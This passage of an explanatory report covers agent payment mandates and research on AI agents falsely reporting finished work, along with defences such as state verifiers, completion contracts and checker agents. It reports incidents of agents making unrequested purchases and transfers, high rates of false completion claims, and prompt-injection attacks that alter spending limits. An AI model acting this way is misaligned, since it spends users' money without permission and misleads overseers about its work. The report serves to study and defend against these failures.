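British companies tried a simpler arrangement in November 2026, when an agent bought nine mini pizzas in a test supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that the agent worked under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that capped spending per transaction and per month, and that it received no account security details. Meta's shopping agent Muse instead pays with the customer's bank card, and a card number does not itself limit how much the agent can spend.

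### An egg order and a token transfer

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, used OpenAI's agent Operator to compare egg prices. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order was $20, so it moved to Instacart. A few minutes later, Fowler's card app alerted him to a purchase there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, the order cost $31.43. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements.

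A $100 limit per payment would not have stopped this order, but a $10 limit would have. Because Fowler had asked only for a comparison, the best limit was to give the agent no permission to pay. AP2 would have required a mandate, which the agent would not have had without Fowler's approval.

However, AP2 protects a purchase only if the companies involved insist on a mandate. Instacart could charge a saved card after an ordinary login, so the shop or the card issuer would have had to refuse the payment for lack of a mandate. Fortune (2026) describes a design in which the retailer checks the user's signed rule at checkout, so that a ban on buying applies even if the agent has wider access to the account.

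In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde made a much larger mistake when it sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token to someone on social media who had asked for a small donation. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* relays the developer's explanation that a session reset erased the agent's record of its balance. The agent then mistook the whole holding for newly bought tokens. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the value at $441,000, but DEXTools reports that the recipient could sell the tokens for only about $40,000.

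A limit on the size of each transfer would have stopped this transfer if the wallet had enforced it instead of relying on the agent's faulty memory. A limit on the total amount transferred would also have worked, but a limit on the number of transfers would not, because the agent needed only one. The agent could not reverse the transfer on the blockchain, so a check afterwards could only have confirmed the loss.

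### Attacks before the signature

Even a correctly signed mandate can authorise something the user does not want. The agent drafts the mandate, and an attacker may influence the draft through a product page or a tool's output. For example, hidden text could make the agent write a ceiling of $1,000 instead of $100, and a hurried user might approve it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of attack in version 0.2. It lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high in at least one of five ways of deploying it.

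Their scores average a standard severity rating with a rating for risks specific to agents, such as tool use and unpredictability. Tampering with what an agent reads before it drafts the mandate scores 7.2 out of 10. The scores assume the operator has added no protections of its own. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-rated threats, but they used a system they had built themselves because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. The attacks are possible, but nobody knows how many real deployments they would work on.

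Research on the first version had already found ways to reuse mandates and to manipulate the agent through injected text. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) argues that AP2 protects what the agent executes but not how it reaches its decision. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse. For injected text, AP2's documentation instead relies on the limits in the mandate to bound the loss if the agent chooses badly. This is reasonable if the user has read the limits and somebody tracks the total spent, but it does not cover an attack that changes the limits before the user signs them.

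*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 flaws in the sample code for version 0.2. One is a gap between check and use when the code redeems payment tokens. The researchers confirmed one flaw on a running server and the rest by analysing the code. They attribute three flaws to the specification itself, including a failure to enforce payee limits. The claim about payee limits is hard to reconcile with the current specification, which requires the credential provider to check the payee whenever a mandate lists permitted payees.

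Another weakness of the specification is that only the merchant, who profits from the sale, has to check the limits on goods beforehand. A dishonest shop could accept an order for the wrong shoes as long as the price and payee were acceptable. The signed records would expose the mismatch only if somebody examined them in a dispute.

### What a valid mandate leaves unproved

A valid mandate does not prove that the user wanted the goods. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The price is easy to check, but the standard limits on goods cover only merchants, product identifiers and quantities. Nobody can enforce "close to the main stage" unless the mandate lists acceptable tickets or a developer defines a new kind of limit. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives a similar example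 of a holiday with a $3,000 budget, where the agent could choose a non-refundable fare or add insurance without asking and still stay within the budget.

A successful Checkout Receipt shows that the shop accepted the order, and a successful Payment Receipt shows that the processor accepted the payment. Neither proves delivery, because both can exist before the shop has packed the shoes. Someone has to check separately whether the shoes arrived.

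Nor does a mandate settle who pays for a mistake. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves the rules for resolving them to others. A signed $100 limit may even make it harder for a user to argue that a $90 purchase was unauthorised. The US retailer Target already treats purchases by an authorised Gemini shopping agent as the customer's own, though customers can return the goods under its usual policy, as Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports. American Express has instead promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by errors of specified agents, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*

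Card companies may also lack the evidence to judge a dispute. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to this information.

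## How often agents report work they did not finish

An agent's final message does not prove that the work is finished. Several studies from 2026 tested the work separately to measure how often these messages are wrong. The studies found widely different rates, partly because they count different things.

### A browser agent on four tasks

In one 2026 experiment, a developer ran a browser agent on four short tasks, 20 times with each of two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. For each task, the developer chose in advance a condition that the page had to meet at the end, and hid it from the agent. For the login task, the page had to show a "Logout" link in place of "Login". When the agent stopped, a test program checked the page against the condition and separately recorded whether the agent claimed to have finished. The table gives the number of false completions in each set of 20 runs,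 meaning runs in which the agent claimed to have finished but the page did not meet the condition.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 | 0 |
| Element count | 18 | 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete to one | 12 | 2 |

The agent falsely reported completion in 91 of 160 runs (57%) and never reported a failure. Another 64 runs succeeded, and the remaining five, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, hit the step limit without a conclusion.

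The 57% false completion rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the element count and dynamic controls tasks, 77 of 80 runs ended in a false completion, out of 91 false completions in total. Four tasks like the login would have given a rate near zero. The developer also argues that neither model is more reliable overall, because gpt-oss-120b did worse at counting and better at deleting. But the counting results differ by only two runs in 20, which could easily be chance.

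A separate test had the opposite result: Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. In this test, the developer ended the session halfway through the login task by clearing the cookies and reloading the page, and the model detected that the login page had come back. So the same model can report a failure, at least when the failure is obvious on the page.

The developer's earlier headline result came from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. In some runs the agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign that it had succeeded, and then clicked it. The agent then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." This happened in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% in individual sessions. The company hosting the model later withdrew it, so nobody can repeat the measurement on the same service.

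Nobody else has replicated any part of the experiment. The developer wrote the test program alone and found several errors in it, including one that had put a warning about a planned disruption into the agent's prompt. Neither of the two remaining models is among the strongest of 2026.

Stronger models have the same problem on harder tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder and tested six agents that read pages as text. Four declared completion in 99% to 100% of runs on the altered tasks, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but their claims were not clearly more accurate, since 55% and 58% of the runs they declared complete had failed.

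### What coding agents claim in real work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, rather than the invented tasks that benchmarks use. It looked for claims by agents that their own records contradicted or did not support.

The researchers studied what kinds of false claims agents make, starting with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reports. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Two researchers compared each claim with the commands, edits and results recorded before the report. They counted a later check only if it concerned the same work in the same state. They classified 339 claims and set aside 56 others because the records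 did not show what had happened.

Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. The researchers divide these into three kinds.

| What the claim overstated | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 110 | The agent reported that all changes to a web form were in place, but the page's separate add and edit controls still used the old text boxes |
| Behaviour under some condition | 71 | The agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100 |
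| What an intermediate result proves | 56 | A plugin passed a test with a stand-in client, and the agent reported that it should start normally, but it hung |

The three counts add up to 237 because a claim can have more than one label. The other three broad categories are misreported observations (45 claims), evidence credited to the wrong source or version (28) and faulty technical explanations (42). The broad categories also overlap, so together they have 350 labels for 339 claims.

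An agent can do much of a task and still falsely report that it is finished. In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review and accept. The pull request came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to a new branch of the main project and reported "Done". But the pull request followed a branch in the fork, so the upload did not update it.

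The user objected because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under another branch name, which changed nothing, and then found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It uploaded the merged work to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained it, without conflicts. Rerunning the 225 tests would not have exposed the mistake, because the code was fine. A state check would have exposed it only by checking which version the pull request pointed to.

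The 69.3% is a share of only those false claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 work reports. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%), and three or more in 57. These claims include miscounts and faulty explanations, so the share of reports that overstate success is probably lower than 37%. The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

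### Detecting false claims from the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim found in the first sample. The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

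| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector raised some of the false alarms because it was too strict. In one report, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

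The researchers determined the correct answers in this test by reading the same records, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers. This is weaker evidence than agreement with the state of the system. FaithDetector also cannot find a failure that happens after the report. In the kettle example, the payment service accepted the refund and later rejected it. The record would contain only the acceptance, so the shop would need to keep checking the refund until a deadline.

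Models did much worse as judges when their verdicts were checked against a database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false completion and one real success, the best arrangement would rate the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies would do so 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen. The model judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

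The two results do not directly conflict, because Advani used older models and asked for a verdict on a whole task, whereas FaithDetector checks one claim at a time. Nobody has tested FaithDetector against the actual state of a system. An operator could use such a detector to choose which reports to examine first, but it does not replace checking the system's actual state.

### Failed tasks that end in a claim of success

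Some studies measure how many of an agent's failed runs it reported as successes. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as lining up dominoes or building a small house from blocks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent could end a task by declaring it complete or by giving up, and a separate program scored the result without showing the agent the score. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Both models are among the strongest of 2026, so false reports of completion are not limited to small models.

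*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares 66 combinations of model, agent platform and benchmark. It examines the failures of one combination closely, the model Kimi K3 on the platform openJiuwen with a set of 63 hard command-line tasks. The agent failed 45 of the tasks. Ten of those runs ended without a final report, and in the other 35 the agent reported that it had verified every requirement. These counts come from a single combination and one run per task, so the result may not hold for other combinations or for a second attempt.

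Customer-service agents had lower rates. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs by models from eight families and used the wording of the final message to separate false claims of success from admissions of failure. One agent, for example, told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database had no such refund. False claims made up 45% of failed runs in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms.

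### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because each is a share of something different. Even within one experiment, the rate depends on the denominator. The table shows the rates for the browser experiment and the robot tasks using three denominators.

| False completions as a share of | Browser experiment | Claude Code with robots | Codex with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
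| All runs | 57% | 25% | 20% |
| Claims of completion | 59% | 26% | 22% |
| Failed runs | 95% | 82% | 71% |

In the browser experiment, the failed runs include the five that hit the step limit. For the robots, each share of all runs is the product of two published rates. Claude Code declared completion in 94.6% of its runs, and 26.0% of those declarations were false. For Codex, the figures were 91.8% and 21.8%.

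The robot agents succeeded at most tasks, so most of their claims were true, even though most of their failures ended in a false claim. In a more extreme case, if the refund agent failed once in 100 tasks and always claimed success, 100% of its failures would end in a false claim, but only 1% of its messages would be false. An operator deciding whether to believe a particular message needs the share of claims that are false, while an operator who relies on the agent to report its failures needs the share of failures that end in a false claim.

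The study of coding agents uses two more denominators. The 69.3% is a share of known false claims, and the 37% is a share of whole reports. Rates also depend on which runs a study excludes. Advani found false claims in 75.8% of failures on a benchmark of everyday app tasks, after leaving out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without stating a result. Counting those runs as failures would lower the rate.

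The tasks also differ in difficulty, and several of the benchmarks were designed to be hard. An operator therefore cannot assume that any of these rates applies to the refund agent. The shop can measure the agent's rate by comparing a sample of its "I have refunded" messages with the payment ledger.

### False completion and deceit

An agent's false claim that it finished its work is deceitful only if the agent has information that the claim is false and makes it in order to mislead. These studies compared agents' claims with results or records and did not test whether the agents intended to mislead.

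Some cases clearly involve no deceit. In one altered web task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to Amazon. It submitted the return, and the researchers' software sent back a forged success message. The agent declared the task finished at its fifth step without opening the order's status page. Its report was false but consistent with everything it had seen.

In one robot task, Codex declared the job complete but mentioned in the same message that a domino had fallen over, which meant the task had failed. Codex probably wasn't trying to hide the failure, since it mentioned the domino, but a program that reads only the completion signal would have recorded a success.

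Three of Kimi K3's failures are harder to classify because a wrong diagnosis and a deliberate excuse could leave the same record. In each, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks, blamed something outside the finished work, such as a fault in its own test program, and then reported that it had verified everything. The work later failed the scoring tests on exactly the points the agent had dismissed.

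A later admission also does not prove that the agent had the correct answer when it wrote its report. In the pull-request case, the agent found the mistake only when it investigated after the user objected. Yang and colleagues also selected cases in which the agent made an admission, so their sample cannot show how often agents persist in a false claim.

A state check catches a false report of completion whether or not the agent meant to mislead, while better feedback to the agent helps only with honest mistakes. An agent that meant to deceive might also tamper with the check, so the operator should keep the check and its credentials where the agent cannot change them.

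### What the evidence shows about causes

Many agents stop looking too early. In the robot tasks, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. Often the agent had received pictures that showed the failure. Bai and colleagues gave the last pictures from each run to a copy of GPT-6 Astra that had not taken part in the work and asked whether the task had succeeded. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

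Codex also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the same model often detected failures it had missed while doing the work. This supports using separate checking agents. However, the test covered only 23 of the 30 tasks, mostly because the researchers left out tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final picture.

*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, found that agents often check only that a file exists or that a command returned successfully. In 41% to 58% of the false completions, depending on the model, the agent had produced the required file or setting but with the wrong contents.

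An agent may also lack a reliable test of its work. In a study by Li and colleagues, no agent platform gave the agent the benchmark's acceptance test, so each agent had to invent its own. One task asked for a chip design whose video output matched a reference image exactly. Kimi K3 wrote its own model of the console and made repairs that reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, got a mismatch of zero and reported a perfect result. In the benchmark's test, 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. On another agent platform, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed.

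Reminders did little to prevent this. In 54 of the 63 tasks, openJiuwen asked the model to recheck every requirement before finishing. The reminder did not determine the outcome in any pair of runs the researchers compared. In the chip task, the agent spent seven more turns rechecking with the same faulty comparison.

Bai and colleagues told their robot agents whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failures in which the agent claimed to have finished fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), and to 75.0% (15 of 20) when the software also retried failed actions. With so few failures, these differences could be chance. Success on every grasp also doesn't guarantee that the robot builds the right thing.

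Sometimes the agent's software, rather than the model, causes the false report. Two of the four agent designs in the app benchmark recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani left them out because this status carried no information about the outcome, and an operator reading it in a log would learn only that the agent had stopped.

The low rate in telecoms suggests that agents make fewer false reports when someone else involved in the task can see the result. In those tasks a simulated customer could also check the state of the system, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could. Advani cautions that this is a single domain whose tasks may differ in other ways. Training may also contribute to false reports if it rewards agents more for finishing than for reporting accurately, but Yang and colleagues note that this explanation still needs testing.

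For tasks with a clear result, an operator can remove one of these causes by telling the agent what counts as finished. The shop could tell the agent in the prompt that a refund is finished when it has posted in the payment ledger, which is the same condition the shop's own state check uses. Disclosing this carries little risk, because an agent without permission to edit the ledger cannot meet the condition without a real refund. The platform would still query the ledger itself.

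## Checking the result until a deadline: service agreements for agents

A shop that tells its refund agent what counts as finished still has to decide when to check. If the platform queries the payment ledger as soon as the agent reports, the refund may not have posted yet, but if it waits without a limit, the customer may never get an answer. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) set a deadline in advance and have a separate program watch for the result until then.

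### What a completion contract contains

The idea comes from service-level agreements, in which a provider promises a measurable result, such as keeping a website available 99.9% of the time. Orzechowski and colleagues instead put the obligation on the service's customer, the agent, which has to bring about a particular state by a particular time.

An operator fills in this completion contract from a template before the agent receives the task. The contract lists the target, a condition that must hold there, the deadline, the party responsible and the steps to take if the deadline is missed. For the cracked kettle, the target could be the order's entry in the payment ledger, the condition a posted refund of $38, and the deadline three days after the request.

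A verifier, ordinary code rather than a second agent, then reads the target at regular intervals. It has read-only access and runs outside the agent's session, so the agent never sees its readings. The platform releases the agent's report of completion only after the verifier has confirmed that the condition holds.

### Verdicts and recovery

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The verifier saw the condition hold at least once by the deadline |
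| Violated | The verifier could read the target but did not see the condition hold in time |
| Not determined | The verifier could not read enough to decide |

A failed reading never counts as success, so the check fails closed.

After a violation, the platform looks for the cause. If the agent never sent a valid request for the right target, the platform reruns the agent with the correct target. If the agent sent a valid request in time but the state did not change, the platform waits and keeps reading the state. If both problems occurred, it does both. If the cause is unclear, it escalates the case and checks once more.

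A task that misses its deadline can still end as "verified after recovery" if the condition holds later, but the record keeps the original violation. If the platform runs out of attempts or time before confirming the condition, the task ends as "unverified". That does not prove failure, because the change could still arrive later.

### The experiment

Orzechowski and colleagues tested this on Onedata, a service that joins independently run storage sites. A change at one site takes time to reach the others, even when everything works. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The condition was that the copy's size matched the original's. In the other task, the agent had to delete a file everywhere, so that no site kept its path or any of its data. Both tasks had a 30-second deadline, and the verifier took a reading every three seconds.

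Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each task eight times, for 56 trials per task. The researchers also ran 56 trials of the copying task with a fault that delayed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds. No copy could arrive in time, although the service accepted the requests and its health monitoring showed nothing wrong.

At first the platform did not hold back any reports, so the researchers could compare five ways of deciding whether a task was complete. Of the 56 healthy copying trials, which had no added delay, 33 met the deadline and 23 missed it. The table gives the number of errors in each set of 56 copying trials.

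| Basis for accepting the task as complete | False completions, healthy | False alarms, healthy | False completions, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 |
| No errors from calls or health monitoring | 14 | 1 | 47 |
| A model's reading of the agent's record | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| The state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

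A false alarm is a trial that met the deadline but that the method rejected or could not decide. Without this column, a method that rejected everything would look perfect. The model that read the agents' records came close to doing that, failing to accept 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions. In the nine false alarms for self-report, the copy arrived in time but the agent never reported completion.

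The zeros in the last row follow from the definition of success and are not an independent finding. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the verifier detected that the condition held by the deadline. They then scored the same rule against that definition, so it could not make an error.

Checking the state at report time made only one error, but that result does not carry over to other tasks either. In the deletion trials, this check accepted 9 of the 16 trials that missed the deadline, not far below the 12 accepted by self-report. A trial counted as fulfilled if a single reading before the deadline showed that the full condition was met, so these nine readings probably came after the deadline or covered only part of the condition, for example the file's path but not the data left at each site.

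### Why agents checked and were still wrong

In 20 of the 21 false reports from the healthy copying trials, the agent had read something back before it reported success.

| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target, which held nothing | 6 |
| The transfer job's status, which showed only a successful submission | 5 |
| The file at the target, where it arrived after the deadline | 5 |
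| The total size of the folder, which the agent mistook for the file's size | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Only the first group ignored a clear sign of failure. The agents that relied on the job's status or the folder's size mistook a related fact for proof of arrival, much as the refund agent treated "accepted" as "paid".

The late arrivals are a milder error because the original prompt did not mention the deadline. These agents correctly reported that the file had arrived, but it had arrived too late. Leaving out these cases would reduce the false completions from 21 to 16.

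Some agents had also sent the file to the wrong place because they gave the site's readable name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call, but nothing changed at the target.

### Telling the agent the contract

The researchers later ran two more sets of 56 healthy copying trials on the same day. One set used the original prompt, and the other added to it the exact target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout.

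| Trials in which the agent | Original prompt | Prompt with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Requested a transfer to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Requested no transfer | 11 | 5 |
| Missed the deadline | 23 | 8 |
| Missed the deadline but reported success | 23 | 6 |

The fuller prompt prevented about two thirds of the missed deadlines, so it is worth including whether or not the platform checks the result. It did much less to make agents report the remaining failures honestly. They still claimed success in six of the eight failed trials, down from 23 of 23, and with so few failures the difference could be chance.

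### Enforcing the contract

In further trials, the platform held back each report until the verifier had confirmed that the condition held. It allowed up to three rounds of checking and 120 seconds for each task.

| Copying trials | Fulfilled at the first attempt | Verified after recovery | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27 | 29 | 0 |
| With the fault | 0 | 53 | 3 |

All 50 deletion trials also ended in a verified completion. The researchers had planned 56 but left out six because the file's two copies were not in place at the start.

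Unlike the first comparison, these trials provide independent evidence. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 copies that the platform accepted, so the true rate of contradicted acceptances is below about 3.4% at 95% confidence. But the later readings tested the same condition as the platform, and the study's settings end polling at 45 seconds, so they would have missed a file with the right size and the wrong contents, or a copy that disappeared an hour later.

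Of the 29 healthy trials that recovered, 16 needed another run of the agent and 13 needed only another check. Enforcement added between 5% and 17% to the model charges for the two Claude models. The verifier used only about a third of one processor core to monitor 100 contracts.

### A repair that lasted less than a second

A weakness of the rule for "fulfilled" is that one good reading is enough, even if the condition stops holding a moment later. A test in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty business software, shows how this could go wrong.

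The researchers altered one task so that an outside process, which the agent could not reach, reintroduced a database fault about once a second, and no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times and required it to state whether it had resolved the fault. It reported success in 11 runs. In each of those runs, it had tried writing to the database, and the write had succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. The benchmark's outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. On the unaltered task, the same configuration repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

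A verifier that takes a reading every three seconds and accepts a repair after one good reading could have made the same mistake as the agent. Incident-Arena instead observes the system for 180 seconds after the agent stops, while simulated users keep sending requests. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. In 782 of the benchmark's 3,000 main trials, the repair was in place when the agent declared it finished but failed after a restart or when the fault was triggered again.

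### A refund that comes back

Payments can reverse much more slowly. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a bank may return a refund, for example if the customer has closed the account. Stripe then marks the refund as failed and puts the money back in the shop's balance, which can take up to 30 days from the posting date.

Suppose this happens to the $38 for the kettle. The table compares a check at report time with two contracts, one with a three-day deadline and one that requires the refund to stay posted for 30 days.

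| Day | Payment ledger | Check at report time | Three-day deadline | Posted for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pending, and the agent reports success | Rejects | Keeps reading | Keeps reading |
| 1 | Posted | Has stopped | Accepts | Starts counting |
| 9 | Failed, with the $38 back in the shop's balance | Has stopped | Has already accepted | Rejects |

The check at report time rejects a refund that is still on its way, and an agent that then tried again might pay twice. The three-day contract accepts a refund that later fails. The 30-day contract gives the right answer but would make the customer wait a month for a reply. The shop can avoid this choice by replying before the check ends. On day 1 it tells the customer that the refund has posted, then it keeps reading the ledger until day 31 and reopens the case if the refund fails.

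A change can also disappear and come back. In one test from *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), a tool began writing a file and stalled. While it was still running, a second attempt wrote the file correctly. The first attempt then resumed, emptied the file and wrote the contents again. A single check would have passed either when the second attempt returned or at the end, but another program could have read the file while it was empty.

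### Choosing the deadline

Orzechowski and colleagues scored their 56 healthy copying trials again with other deadlines.

| Deadline in seconds | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed it | 56 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 20 |

In 19 trials the file never arrived, because the agent had requested no transfer or named the wrong target. Whether any other trial counted as a violation depended on the deadline. With a ten-second deadline, every trial would have counted as one, including those in which the agent did everything right. An operator can avoid this by first timing ordinary successful tasks, then setting a deadline longer than nearly all of them took. A longer deadline adds little delay when the task succeeds, because the platform can release the report at the first good reading, but it delays the discovery of a failure.

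### Retrying a request that may still arrive

Running the agent again after a missed deadline is safe when the task is copying a file, since copying the same file again changes nothing, but it could issue a refund twice if the first request is still in transit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services in which requests timed out or failed in other ways. When an action had taken effect and only the response was lost, the stronger models usually checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of trials.

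Better checking cannot fully solve this. The agent cannot tell a lost request from a slow one, because in both cases it sees a timeout and then a ledger with no refund. An agent that eventually resends lost requests will therefore also resend a slow one if the delay is longer than the agent waits, and both the original and the resent request will take effect.

Waiting helps if the operator knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% even with an assumed limit of one hour, and the average task took 50 minutes.

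An idempotency key works better. The client sends this code with a request, and the service carries out requests with the same code at most once. When every service accepted keys, agents achieved 92% under the same variable delays, in about a minute per task. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. The platform can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself. In the kettle example, it would attach the same key to every attempt at the refund.

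### Conditions that omit part of the task

A verifier can test only the condition it is given. The condition "a posted refund of $38 against this order" would still be met if the agent had refunded the customer twice, so the shop should require exactly one refund.

Conditions that test only whether something exists are especially weak. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give the example of an invoice record that exists but lacks required fields. Their check also compares the invoice number and amount. They warn that overly strict checks can cause needless retries when a service is slow to show a change, so their verifier can return "unknown" as well as true or false.

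An agent may also do more than the task requires. In an example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent had to answer a client's complaint by email. Four of the eleven models tested also added an unrequested comment to a linked support ticket. A check for the reply alone would pass all four.

The system itself can make extra changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which causes the database to create a notification automatically. A check that reads only the invoice confirms the payment status but misses the notification. The paper's program, EffectMatch, runs the command in a database transaction and lists every change within a defined area. If the list differs from what the application approved, EffectMatch cancels the transaction before any change becomes permanent. Somebody must specify all the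 permitted changes in advance, and the database must be able to hold changes back during the check. A transaction cannot hold back a payment sent to an outside company, so in that case EffectMatch can only stop the steps that depend on the payment.

### Actions with no readable state

Some actions leave no record that a verifier can read. One of the social networks in Li's simulation offered no way to list earlier posts, so an agent whose request timed out could not check whether the post had appeared. The stronger models duplicated only 13% of such actions, compared with 28% to 31% of the unkeyed actions they could read back, because they asked a human operator for help in 87% of cases. That result depends on a simulated operator who could see what had really happened. On a real social network, the operator would at least have to open the site and look.

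A checker can confirm only part of an email's outcome. A Sent folder can show that a message left, but not that the customer received or read it, and in Li's simulation the folder's search results lagged by two minutes. *Verify by Doing* (2026) limits the conclusion in such cases to the observed effect. Its rules do not treat lack of access to the final state as proof of failure, or a successful response as proof of every consequence. A draft is enough only if the task asked for nothing more.

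If no state is available to check, a platform can use receipts instead, which are the records that tools return when a call succeeds. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes letting an agent finish only if every required receipt exists, belongs to the task and records a success. This would catch an agent that never made the call, but not the refund that the payment service accepted and then rejected an hour later, because the receipt for the acceptance would be genuine.

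A completion check also comes too late to recall a message the agent has sent. In the kettle example, the shop could let the agent only draft the message. Once the verifier has found the refund in the ledger, the platform's code would send the draft, with an idempotency key if the mail service accepts one, and store the service's response. The shop would then know that the service had accepted one message about a posted refund, but not whether the customer had seen it.

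## A separate checker that never sees the agent's account: StateAct

The verifier in a completion contract tests a condition that an operator wrote in advance. Many tasks have no such condition because nobody has worked out how to test, for example, whether a list of 40 sales leads is up to date. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the check to a second instance of the model, which has to work out from the user's instruction what the finished result should look like.

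### How the finish gate works

StateAct is an agent platform from Salesforce for long tasks on a desktop computer. Its main agent mostly writes code that reads and changes files and application data directly. A helper agent handles the few steps that need a mouse. When the main agent declares the task finished, the platform starts the finish gate, a new model instance that receives only the original instruction and access to the machine. The gate accepts the work or sends it back with a description of the fault.

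In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's own data contained only eight. The gate read the calendar's data and rejected the work.

Each restriction on the gate prevents a different mistake.

| Restriction | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The gate receives none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons for finishing | The agent's account persuades the gate, or the gate inherits a mistaken plan |
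| The gate cannot make changes with the file editor | The gate repairs or damages the work it is judging |
| The gate reads the saved file or the application's stored data | The gate accepts work that appears on the screen but was never saved |
| The gate rejects evidence found only in files the agent made on the side | The gate accepts a complete copy when the real result is incomplete |
| The gate can send work back at most three times | The agent and the gate keep each other running without end |

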